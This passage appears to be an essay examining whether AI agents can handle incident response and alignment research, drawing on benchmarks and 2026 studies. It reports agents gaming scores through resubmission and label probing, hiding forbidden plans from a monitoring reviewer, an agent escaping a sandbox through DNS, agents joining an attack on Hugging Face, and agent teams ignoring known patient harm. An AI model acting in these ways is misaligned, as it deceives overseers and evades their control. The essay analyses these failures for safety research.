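| OpenRCA | Diagnosis only | 11.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | About 35% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |

The OpenRCA score roughly tripled in about a year, and the leading models are now several generations beyond Opus 4.6, so neither benchmark supports a claim that models can't diagnose failures. The scores also depend on the software around the model. A model can't read all 68 gigabytes of data, so it has to write programs to search them, and a poor search can miss an answer that the model would otherwise have identified.

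All-or-nothing marking may understate how useful the agents are in practice. An agent that names the right server and the right minute but calls a full disk a memory fault gets no credit, although its answer would still help an engineer. The scores can also overstate an agent's ability. If three components could plausibly be at fault, a random guess is right one time in three, and a correct guess scores the same as a correct diagnosis.

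### What operators report

Some large companies have reported how well such tools work on the companies' own failures. *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (Meta, 2024) describes a system that looks for the code change behind a new problem. Simple rules, such as who owns the affected code, narrow thousands of recent changes to a few hundred. A language model trained on Meta's past investigations then ranks these in batches until five remain. When Meta replayed old investigations, using only what engineers knew when they opened each one, the system identified the cause 42 per cent of the time.

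An accuracy of 42 per cent could save engineers a lot of time if they can quickly reject wrong suggestions, but it would be too low to let the system roll back changes by itself. Meta's engineers recognised that a confident wrong answer could mislead people, and wanted the system to withhold answers when its confidence was low.

Microsoft's RCACopilot relies more openly on what engineers already know. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers write a procedure for each type of alert, specifying which evidence the software should collect. The language model compares that evidence with similar past incidents and predicts the category of cause. On a year of Microsoft's incidents, it scored up to 0.766 for accuracy.

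This is higher than the benchmark scores, but choosing a category is easier than naming a component, a reason and a minute. The system also had help that the benchmarks don't provide, because engineers had turned some of their relational tacit knowledge into procedures and the model could look up how earlier incidents ended. By then, Microsoft had used the part that collects evidence for more than four years, since before ChatGPT existed, while the part that makes predictions was newer and less proven.

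Both accounts come from the companies that built the tools, and both scores come from replayed incidents. A replay can't show what happens when an engineer reads a plausible but wrong suggestion and stops investigating. Both accounts are from 2024, so they are better evidence of what helps a model than of how well current models perform.

### What the tests leave out

The engineer knew from this service's earlier failures that a backlog usually took fifteen minutes to clear. An agent that first sees an application in a benchmark has no such history. It may know that errors should fall gradually as a backlog clears, but not whether forty seconds is strange for this service. A real company could give it the old incident records. The benchmarks may therefore underestimate what an agent could do with local history, but they don't measure whether it would use that history well.

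The benchmarks also leave out false alarms, which probably makes the agents look better than they are. If every test contains a fault, an agent that always reports a fault is never wrong about whether there is one. Real alerts are often harmless. Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts a month, of which 10 are serious. An agent catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly escalates only 5 per cent of the others. It will escalate about 58 alerts a month, about 49 of them false, and the people who receive them may soon start to ignore the agent. Making the agent less willing to escalate would reduce the false alarms, but it would probably then miss some of the nine serious alerts it now catches.

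A restart in a test application does no harm. In the payment company, restarting a database might lose transactions, and rolling back a release might leave the old version unable to read new records. An agent that tries one repair after another until the alerts clear can do well on a benchmark and still be dangerous in a real payment system. A useful score would deduct points for damage done by failed repairs and give credit for leaving a system alone when the evidence is too weak to justify a repair.

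Engineers also rely on colleagues during an incident. The Etsy engineers solved their homepage failure in a conversation among eight people, who proposed and rejected theories. An engineer can ask the person who wrote the release whether it touched the error counter, or learn from a support worker that customers are still complaining. An agent working alone in a test can't ask anyone, and its score doesn't reflect whether it knows whom to contact.

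### Problems that belong to nobody

Companies can give agents colleagues by running several together, but a recent set of experiments suggests that this can make an oversight more likely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams made of the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In the main experiment, agents had to build software that decides whether intensive care patients should get treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs 4,000 dollars and discharging one costs 500. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to 1,000 dollars or less.

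The agents couldn't meet both goals. The average cost per patient is $500 plus $35 for each of the 100 test patients the software treats, so the budget allows at most 14 treatments. Twenty-eight of the patients had sepsis, so even perfect software would have missed half of them if it stayed within the budget. Catching 27 would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to prioritize, and the researchers used the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score.

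Each team had a manager that divided the work into eight parts and eight coders that each built one part and couldn't message one another. The team's safety score was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and 36 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. The difference was 5 points or less with two less capable models. More capable models didn't consistently have larger gaps on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a single agent, or a team on one task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will behave on another task.

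To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. The teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, and so less likely to discover that it would send sick patients home. When an agent in a team did discover this, it was less likely to try to fix the problem. It might treat the problem as another agent's responsibility, find a reason to accept the result, or carry on without mentioning it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists' term for bystanders each leaving it to someone else to help.

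It can be reasonable for an agent to stay within its assigned task. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work whenever it has a doubt could also do harm. The problem was that the manager had assigned the eight parts, but nobody had the job of checking whether they worked safely together.

The researchers then tried several remedies. They told the manager to write a document of safety requirements, or to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. They also tried a group chat and several forms of review. For some of these remedies, they estimated how much of the improvement remained after accounting for whether agents had tested the software, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

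| Set-up | Safety score compared with the ordinary team | Difference left after accounting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points | +3.9 |
| Group chat | +12.5 (may be chance) | +3.2 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +6.4 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +12.0 |

The safety lead seems to have helped mainly by getting somebody to test the software and act on the results. The document hardly changed how often agents did this, but it apparently made each coder write its own part more cautiously, which would explain why using both worked best. Reviews didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer who sees only one part at a time may have little chance of noticing a fault that appears when the parts run together.

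This explanation calls for some caution. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its judgments, though it had to quote evidence for each one. Runs in which agents tested their software may also have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. A lower safety score here also partly reflects a team keeping closer to its budget, which someone has to care about for budgets to work.

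Although the agents were building software, the same thing could happen during an outage. The payment company might assign one agent to the release, one to the database and one to the error graph. Each could correctly report that its own part now looked normal, and none would have checked whether customers could pay. The remedy would be to make one agent responsible for checking that and let it test the whole payment path, whichever part the fault is in.

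### Stopping a run

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped the closed environment where the company was training and testing it. The agent was working on an information-search task and wasn't supposed to have internet access. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the agent could still use a DNS resolver, the service that turns a website's name into a numerical address. The agent found that it could use this service to send questions to a public chatbot.

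The monitoring worked quickly. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff had to end it manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI already had a rule for such cases. It had tightened its procedures after hundreds of its agents took part in a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the changes include a requirement to pause a run if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. If the 30 minutes are counted from the alert, this rule would have ended the September run about 42 minutes after the first query,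 two hours earlier than it actually ended.

Staff may have decided early on to stop the run and then struggled to do it, or they may have spent most of the delay working out whether they needed to. Better machinery for stopping runs would fix only the first problem. Stan's report shows when the alert fired and when the run ended, but not when anybody decided to end it.

OpenAI has since built a better system for stopping its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every job in which the company's researchers run a model. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene". The company designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop models' output if Control Room itself goes down. These are good engineering choices, because models shouldn't keep producing output when nobody can stop them. But the 35 seconds don't include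 the time a person or rule takes to decide to intervene.

In that decision, stopping is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that an alert is real, L is the harm from carrying on if it is, and C is the harm from stopping. If an alert has only a 2 per cent chance of being real, stopping is still right when L is more than 50 times C. A computer can do the multiplication, but it is hard to estimate p for a kind of behaviour nobody has seen before, or L for an agent whose next step nobody can predict.

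The 30-minute rule avoids some of this difficulty by making a pause the default. Staff don't have to prove that the alert is real, so they are less tempted to wait for more evidence while the run continues. They still have to judge what would show that an alert is false, and an engineer under pressure to keep an expensive run going may accept a weaker explanation. Half an hour is also a long time for software that works much faster than people do.

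A model could help by gathering the evidence for and against an alert within seconds. None of the tests described so far measures whether it would reach the right decision. A fair test would include false alerts, because a model that always recommended stopping would never miss a real one. Similarly, some models in Kopka and Feufel's study almost never told a patient to stay at home.

### Deciding that it is over

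After the run ended, OpenAI stopped all use of its most capable models in training and testing. Kahn quotes the company as saying that before restarting it would have "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming, in which people or models attack the system to find weaknesses. The pause lasted until 1 October.

The first condition is fairly easy to check, since engineers can try to reach the chatbot by the same route. The second requires judgment, because attackers may find nothing either because the system is secure or because they weren't clever enough. This is a practical case of Collins's experimenters' regress. More testing makes a hidden gap less likely, but someone eventually has to decide that the system has been tested enough.

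OpenAI had faced the same decision in August and got it at least partly wrong. It paused training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, improved its controls and resumed. A month after it announced the improvements, an agent found a gap in them and sent questions to a chatbot. This shows that a team can fix the faults it knows about and still miss others. The decision to resume may not have been careless, since no amount of testing could have guaranteed that there were no gaps left, and sending questions to a chatbot is far less serious than attacking another company.

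The extent of an incident may be unclear too. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research group, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If so, closing the route to the chatbot would have dealt with only part of what happened that weekend.

On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on a leading model. The company admitted that these documents would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations. Even an imperfect document would require someone to state why it is safe to continue, and others could then look for weak points in the reasoning, as Collins did with Barish's argument about noise. OpenAI's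 *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds that the company's strongest models now continually test its containment. These models have taken over part of the search for gaps, but there is a separate review before a model moves to its next stage.

The payment engineer's problem is smaller but has the same structure. Ten minutes after the rollback, the alerts have cleared and the runbook allows her to close the incident. ITBench's main test of a repair would count this as a success. An agent that had learned to aim for cleared alerts would have good reason to close the incident, even if the alerts had cleared only because failing requests were no longer reaching the error counter.

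Researchers could test this judgment directly by taking the records of several hundred past incidents, cutting each one off when the alerts cleared, and asking an agent whether to close the incident, keep watching or check something in particular. Some of the incidents would have been over by then. The agent would lose marks for closing the others and for keeping engineers awake unnecessarily, and it would gain marks for asking for a useful check, such as a count of incoming payments.

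## Can models judge and carry out alignment research?

Unlike most incident teams, alignment researchers may never learn that they trusted a result too soon, or may learn only after a company has released the model. So it matters which parts of their work they give to agents. Agents have done very well at running experiments to improve a score that people have defined. The evidence that they can choose good questions or interpret results is much weaker.

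### Nine agents and one score

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that do the work better than they can. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers look for a way to train a stronger model on those labels so that it outperforms the weak one.

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described giving this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people preferred. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

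(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the student would reach if it trained on correct labels. Suppose that is 80 per cent and the teacher's accuracy is 60 per cent. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 64.6 per cent has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, or 0.23 of it. One that reaches 79.4 per cent has recovered 0.97 of the gap.

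Those accuracies are invented, but 0.23 and 0.97 are the real results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best attempt recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they could invent methods, while the two researchers only tuned existing ones. It is better evidence of what $18,000 can buy on a problem like this than of whether one agent is a better researcher than one person.

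The agents worked separately but shared their findings and code. Each had a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two people. This small amount of human direction therefore helped a lot, but agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they could choose their own steps, they tended to run a small test of an idea's main assumption before a full experiment, as an experienced researcher might.

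Agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that the number of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. This is plausible for a task in which each training run took under two hours and a server scored every attempt, because an agent that can test many ideas quickly has less need to predict which will work.

### Away from the original data

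When the researchers applied the agents' best method to judging maths answers and computer code, it scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was still twice the human result. The agents' second method scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The score rose by half a point, which is small enough to be noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report says it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the method that recovered 0.97 may never have been tested this way.

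Wen and colleagues tried a method that estimates how often the teacher is wrong about different kinds of example, then corrects the teacher's labels by combining that estimate with the strong model's own leanings. On the production data, these leanings were too weak to correct many of the labels. The researchers suspect they measured the leanings too crudely, by asking the model for a single-letter answer, so a better attempt might have worked.

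### Ways to a higher score

The agents also gamed the score. A server marked their answers and let them submit as often as they liked, so an agent could find the correct label by changing one answer, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score went up. Agents did this for the five answers they were least sure of. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to be judging.

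None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

Training is partly random, so agents could train the same method many times and keep the luckiest version. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring had in effect turned their final test into practice material. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, though a method that was merely lucky on chat replies would be unlikely to score 0.94 on maths.

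### Ten measured failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for up to two days. Each attempt trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks.

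The score is again the share of a gap closed, this time the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect score. If a model is honest in 70 per cent of tests before training and 97 per cent afterwards, it has closed 27 of the 30 missing points, or 0.9. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. If an agent closes 0.9 of two gaps and none of a third, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed while neglecting one benchmark.

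| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it has information against | 82% |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request wrapped in a trick | 67% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
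| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, and the leading methods improved the model's score on it in all ten cases. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in audits with Petri, a tool designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

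For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers couldn't see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the top scorer from roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic compares the 85 per cent of the deception gap closed by the agents with 20 per cent for people, but the 20 per cent is an average of six human proposals. By Anthropic's account, the agents' best method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human one.

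Starting the agents from the human researchers' ideas didn't help either, as they did about equally well in 30 runs with those ideas and 30 without. All of the agents had read a survey of published methods and relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. The researchers' written proposals seem to have added little to the literature on these well-studied problems. But a researcher's sense of when to distrust a benchmark wouldn't help an agent whose task is to raise the benchmark score.

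Chen and colleagues then tested a setup closer to how a company might use such agents. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent closed 65 per cent of the gap with some 2,400 training examples, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is impressive, but the agent was improving the model's Petri score directly, so Petri no longer served as an independent check. Anthropic's full training also has to address problems outside these ten.

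A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts across the main experiments. In most cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues warn that it might miss an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating.

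### Choosing the next experiment

The agents' success does not come only from trying many ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments when processor time is limited. Its eight tasks included building training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote all the code. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

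Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the processor time that the best expert used to reach the same score. Its multiplier was 2.3, so if the expert used 40 hours, the model would typically need about 17. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks. Even the low end is slightly better than the best expert, which is good evidence that models have some research taste of their own.

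This is a limited kind of taste. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the model a problem and a score, and chose tasks that were easy to verify with quick feedback. A research team also has to decide which problems deserve months of work, and often nobody can score that decision.

### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models choose between safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. They began with 93 proposals that people had written for four-month projects in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some more. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. One proposal would test whether an AI system trying to evade its monitors benefits from noticing their side effects, such as delays.

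Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher). Four of them read each set. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

To make the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and still felt strongly confident about both. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. These rules left 92 pairs. A model is right about a pair if it picks the proposal that this researcher scored higher.

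To estimate how well another person would do, they drew scores at random from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the one who supplied the label. These scores agreed with the label 77 per cent of the time. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83 per cent, so the 77 per cent figure may be slightly too low.

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent. Kimi K3 scored 59 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41. Random guessing would average 50 per cent, but with only 92 pairs it would score anywhere from about 40 to 60 per cent nineteen times out of twenty. The best of 19 random guessers would, on average, score close to 60. Fable 5's result is more convincing than this suggests, because its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent as its effort level increased. Most of the other differences between models could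 be luck. Claude Opus 5 scored 51 per cent when told to predict a researcher's choice, but 62 per cent when asked for its own judgment.

Models made some of their mistakes because they considered how well each proposal answered the original question, although they had been told to judge it as a project and not worry about that. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 was right only 31 per cent of the time when it could see the question and 47 per cent when it couldn't. On the other 74 pairs, with the questions visible, it was right 69 per cent of the time, not far below the researchers' 76. The models may have judged the proposals as answers because developers train them to answer whatever question they are given.

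### What the examples taught

A newcomer to a research group learns its taste partly by seeing which ideas senior colleagues praise and which they criticise. Baig and colleagues tried something similar with models by showing them other proposals along with the researchers' scores and comments. With these examples, Kimi K3 improved from 59 to 66 per cent, but Opus 5 fell from 51 to 41 per cent.

In their written reasons, the models often used the examples to find crude shortcuts. In one case, the model inferred that one researcher marked down work relying on synthetic data (training text written by a model) and liked security studies of real software. It then looked for those features in the new proposals, and wrote nothing about whether either project would make advanced AI safer.

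The task partly encouraged this, because the model's instructions in the main version were to predict one researcher's taste and set aside its own. Studying that researcher's habits is a sensible way to do that. But a model that had learned only those habits would reject an excellent project just because it used synthetic data.

### What the labels measure

The labels in TASTE record which project in each pair researchers preferred. Nobody carried out the projects to find out which the field would learn more from, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

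The preferences also come from very few people. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38 of those. Others checked most of the labels, but only after the filtering had selected pairs that those two felt sure about.

A model wrote all 50 proposals, and the labelling researchers gave only eight of them a 4 or 5, so the benchmark barely tests the ability to choose between a good idea and an excellent one. In an earlier trial, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in a real selection round for the fellowship without telling the judges. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written them, so a proposal can seem normal to experienced readers even when they rank it last.

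Another way to measure taste is to compare a model's ideas with what researchers go on to publish. *IdeaTaste* (2026) did this for more than 90,000 proposals by six models in four research areas. The models reached about 26 per cent of the human level at matching the papers that researchers cited and 18 per cent at matching the researchers' ideas. They often found the topics that a research community took up, but rarely its concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts gave the lowest ratings to the models' ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that these weren't mostly good ideas the community had overlooked.

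### Whether there is a standard to learn

Before discussion or filtering, the researchers in the TASTE study agreed with one another 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. The next table shows how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other discussion pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
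| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't increase agreement among the researchers overall. It seems to have helped only when they were confident, and the 68 per cent figure is based on only 58 comparisons. Averaging two people's initial scores didn't produce the same improvement, so the discussion itself may have contributed. When researchers were confident and their preference was large, agreement reached about 80 per cent.

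Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 recorded disagreements by cause. About a third came from gaps in relational knowledge, where somebody had misread a proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work. In another 44 per cent, the researchers had different expectations of a technique or of future AI systems, or disagreed about how much weight to give importance, novelty and practicality.

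Collins's gravitational-wave physicists shared enough collective tacit knowledge to ignore the same fringe paper. Alignment researchers seem to share a standard for clear cases, but not much of one for ordinary proposals. They have had little chance to develop one, because their field is young and they rarely find out whether a judgment about future systems was right. Some of the disagreement may also have arisen because the researchers sometimes scored work outside their own specialty.

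A model can't acquire a standard that the group doesn't yet have. Its low score on TASTE therefore reflects both the model's weakness and noise in the human judgments it is scored against. The gap between 60 and 77 per cent suggests that the weakness is real, but both figures come from pairs on which people were unusually likely to agree.

Agreement is better on a narrower task. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and rated the quality of each using a detailed rubric. For about 50 arguments, four to six people gave ratings and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. The raters agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them. Opus 5 scored highest among the models on an index that combines this test with two others, with 73.6 against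 about 91 for a perfect performance.

Judging one argument may be easier than judging a four-month project. The rubric may also have put part of the raters' tacit standard into words, which would make it easier for a model to learn. But one person, Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so models may be learning her standard more than the field's.

### Errors that nobody catches

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that poor judgment of this kind could make automated alignment research dangerous even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents does the research used to decide whether the next is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing an aim of its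 own).

Reaching that estimate involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These have no clear criteria for success, and people make consistent mistakes when judging them. One such task is deciding what a test result implies about a model's behaviour outside the test. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.

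Another such task is combining evidence that shares a weakness. Suppose ten studies each have a one in ten chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. Now suppose half of each study's risk comes from an assumption they all share, which has a one in twenty chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten miss the model is then about one in twenty. Each study is still as reliable on its own, but a reader who doesn't notice the shared assumption will be far too confident in the combined result.

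People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that agents' errors will be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test", where the model under test can read the name. Copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. Agents can also produce more work than anyone has time to check, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

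Scientists can usually recover from poor judgment because later results expose it. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get a second attempt if a favourable assessment leads a company to deploy a dangerous model. Training agents on human ratings wouldn't solve the problem, because the ratings contain the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers could either train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or break hard judgments into parts that people can check. Neither approach yet deals well with shared weaknesses in the evidence.

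Much of this is a forecast. The paper doesn't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in agents' research than in people's, and its authors accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to spot. The April experiment supports their concern about unfamiliar mistakes, since its researchers foresaw none of the agents' tricks. But the researchers found those tricks afterwards, on a task where a suspiciously good score gave them a place to start looking.

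Chen and colleagues reply that their own work is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. This is a fair point about individual fixes, but people still had to choose the benchmarks and judge how well the results reflect a model's behavior in use. Chen and colleagues admit that an agent has no benchmark to work toward when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built one.

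### The case for automating anyway

Alignment research is short of people. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, and that time spent on well-defined problems takes researchers away from the vaguer ones that most need human judgment. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. If agents are also speeding up the work that makes models more capable, safety research done only by people could fall behind.

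Cooper and colleagues add that once models match human experts at reducing AI risk, their output could far exceed what people produce without them. Much may then depend on whether models reach that level before or after they become dangerous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers the project very important and thinks it has a real chance of success, but warns that it could fail in many ways.

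A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *can we safely automate alignment research* doubts that safety can keep up by this route. The commenter argues that developers can ultimately measure capability progress by something as plain as revenue and can try again after a failure, while progress in alignment depends on human judgment that may be faulty. If so, capability research may always be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* raises a more immediate worry, that early successes will make people complacent just as the margin for error shrinks.

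These objections don't show that people should do the work alone. If a company is going to train its next model anyway, someone will have to judge whether it is safe, and without the agents' help that person would have fewer experiments to rely on. Bowkis and colleagues give good reason to distrust a favourable assessment assembled mostly by agents. Their argument is strongest against a policy of handing over responsibility once agents outperform people on every relevant test, because nobody can reliably score the hardest tasks.

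### The researcher's 3 per cent

The hypothetical alignment researcher saw deception fall from 30 to 3 per cent of test scenarios. An automated researcher could well have produced this result. By the August study's measure, it closes 90 per cent of the gap, slightly more than the agents closed on their own deception benchmarks.

He distrusts the result partly because deception fell just as steeply in kinds of scenario the training hadn't covered. Chen and colleagues treat improvement on a hidden benchmark as evidence that a fix is real. It often is, but a model that had learned to recognise tests would improve on hidden tests too. A score of 3 per cent also doesn't reflect the oddly careful phrasing of the answers.

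He could adopt a precaution from their work on larger models, where they rejected any method that made a model more aware that it was being tested. This would help if the model shows some sign of recognising the test, but perhaps not if it recognises the test without showing it.

He might also ask an agent whether the follow-up study should use fresh scenarios based on real conversations or look inside the model for activity that differs between tests and ordinary use. The results from TASTE give him little reason to rely on its choice, but agents cost a few dollars an hour, so he could have them run both studies. If the fresh scenarios showed 4 per cent deception and the search found a faint signal that might mean the model recognises tests, he would have to decide whether the signal was strong enough to delay the model's release, and his colleagues might well disagree.

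## What can be handed to a model, and how can its judgment be checked?

The alignment researcher can let agents run both follow-up studies and still decide about the release himself. Much safety work divides this way, because an agent can be good enough for one part of a job and too risky for another. To help sort the parts, a team can ask whether anyone can check the result, whether a mistake would show up soon, and whether people could undo it.

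The first two questions are close to Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting a person's intuition. The third is about the consequences of an error. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from the company's models.

### Four tasks

Two of these tasks come from the payment outage and two from the deception study.

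| Task | Can anyone check the result? | How soon would a mistake show? | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the software change behind an outage | Yes, by reading the code or trying a rollback | Within minutes | Yes, if the agent can only read data |
| Close the incident | Yes, but only by comparing attempted and completed payments | Within hours, if somebody looks | They can reopen it, but not recover lost sales |
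| Find a training method that lowers a deception score | The score, yes; whether the model is more honest, less so | About half an hour for the score | Yes, by discarding the trained model |
| Decide that 3 per cent deception is low enough for release | Hardly | After months, or never | Only partly |

Engineers can let an agent identify on its own which change caused a problem. If it blames the wrong one, they lose some time. Letting it roll the change back is a separate decision, because a rollback can itself do damage. It therefore makes sense to grant permission for particular actions, however good the agent is in general.

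Closing the incident is less suitable for the agent, because a wrong closure leaves customers unable to pay until somebody notices, whereas keeping an incident open needlessly loses an engineer some sleep. The company could let the agent keep an incident open or wake someone on its own authority, but require a person to close it. This would fail if the agent kept nearly everything open, because tired engineers would soon be closing incidents without checking them.

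The experiments on automated researchers showed that agents are very well suited to searching for a training method. People would do better to spend their time checking whether a lower score still means a more honest model.

All three answers count against handing the release decision to a model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo what the model has already done, and it can't recall weights it has published. A person should make this decision, though an agent could look for objections to it. A good objection is often easier to check than to find. For example, once Collins had asked whether LIGO's prototype used power recycling, Barish could answer in a sentence.

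When a model searches a set of records, people can check what it found by reading it, but checking that it missed nothing requires another search. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic used an agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems, and announced three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across them in August, while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident.

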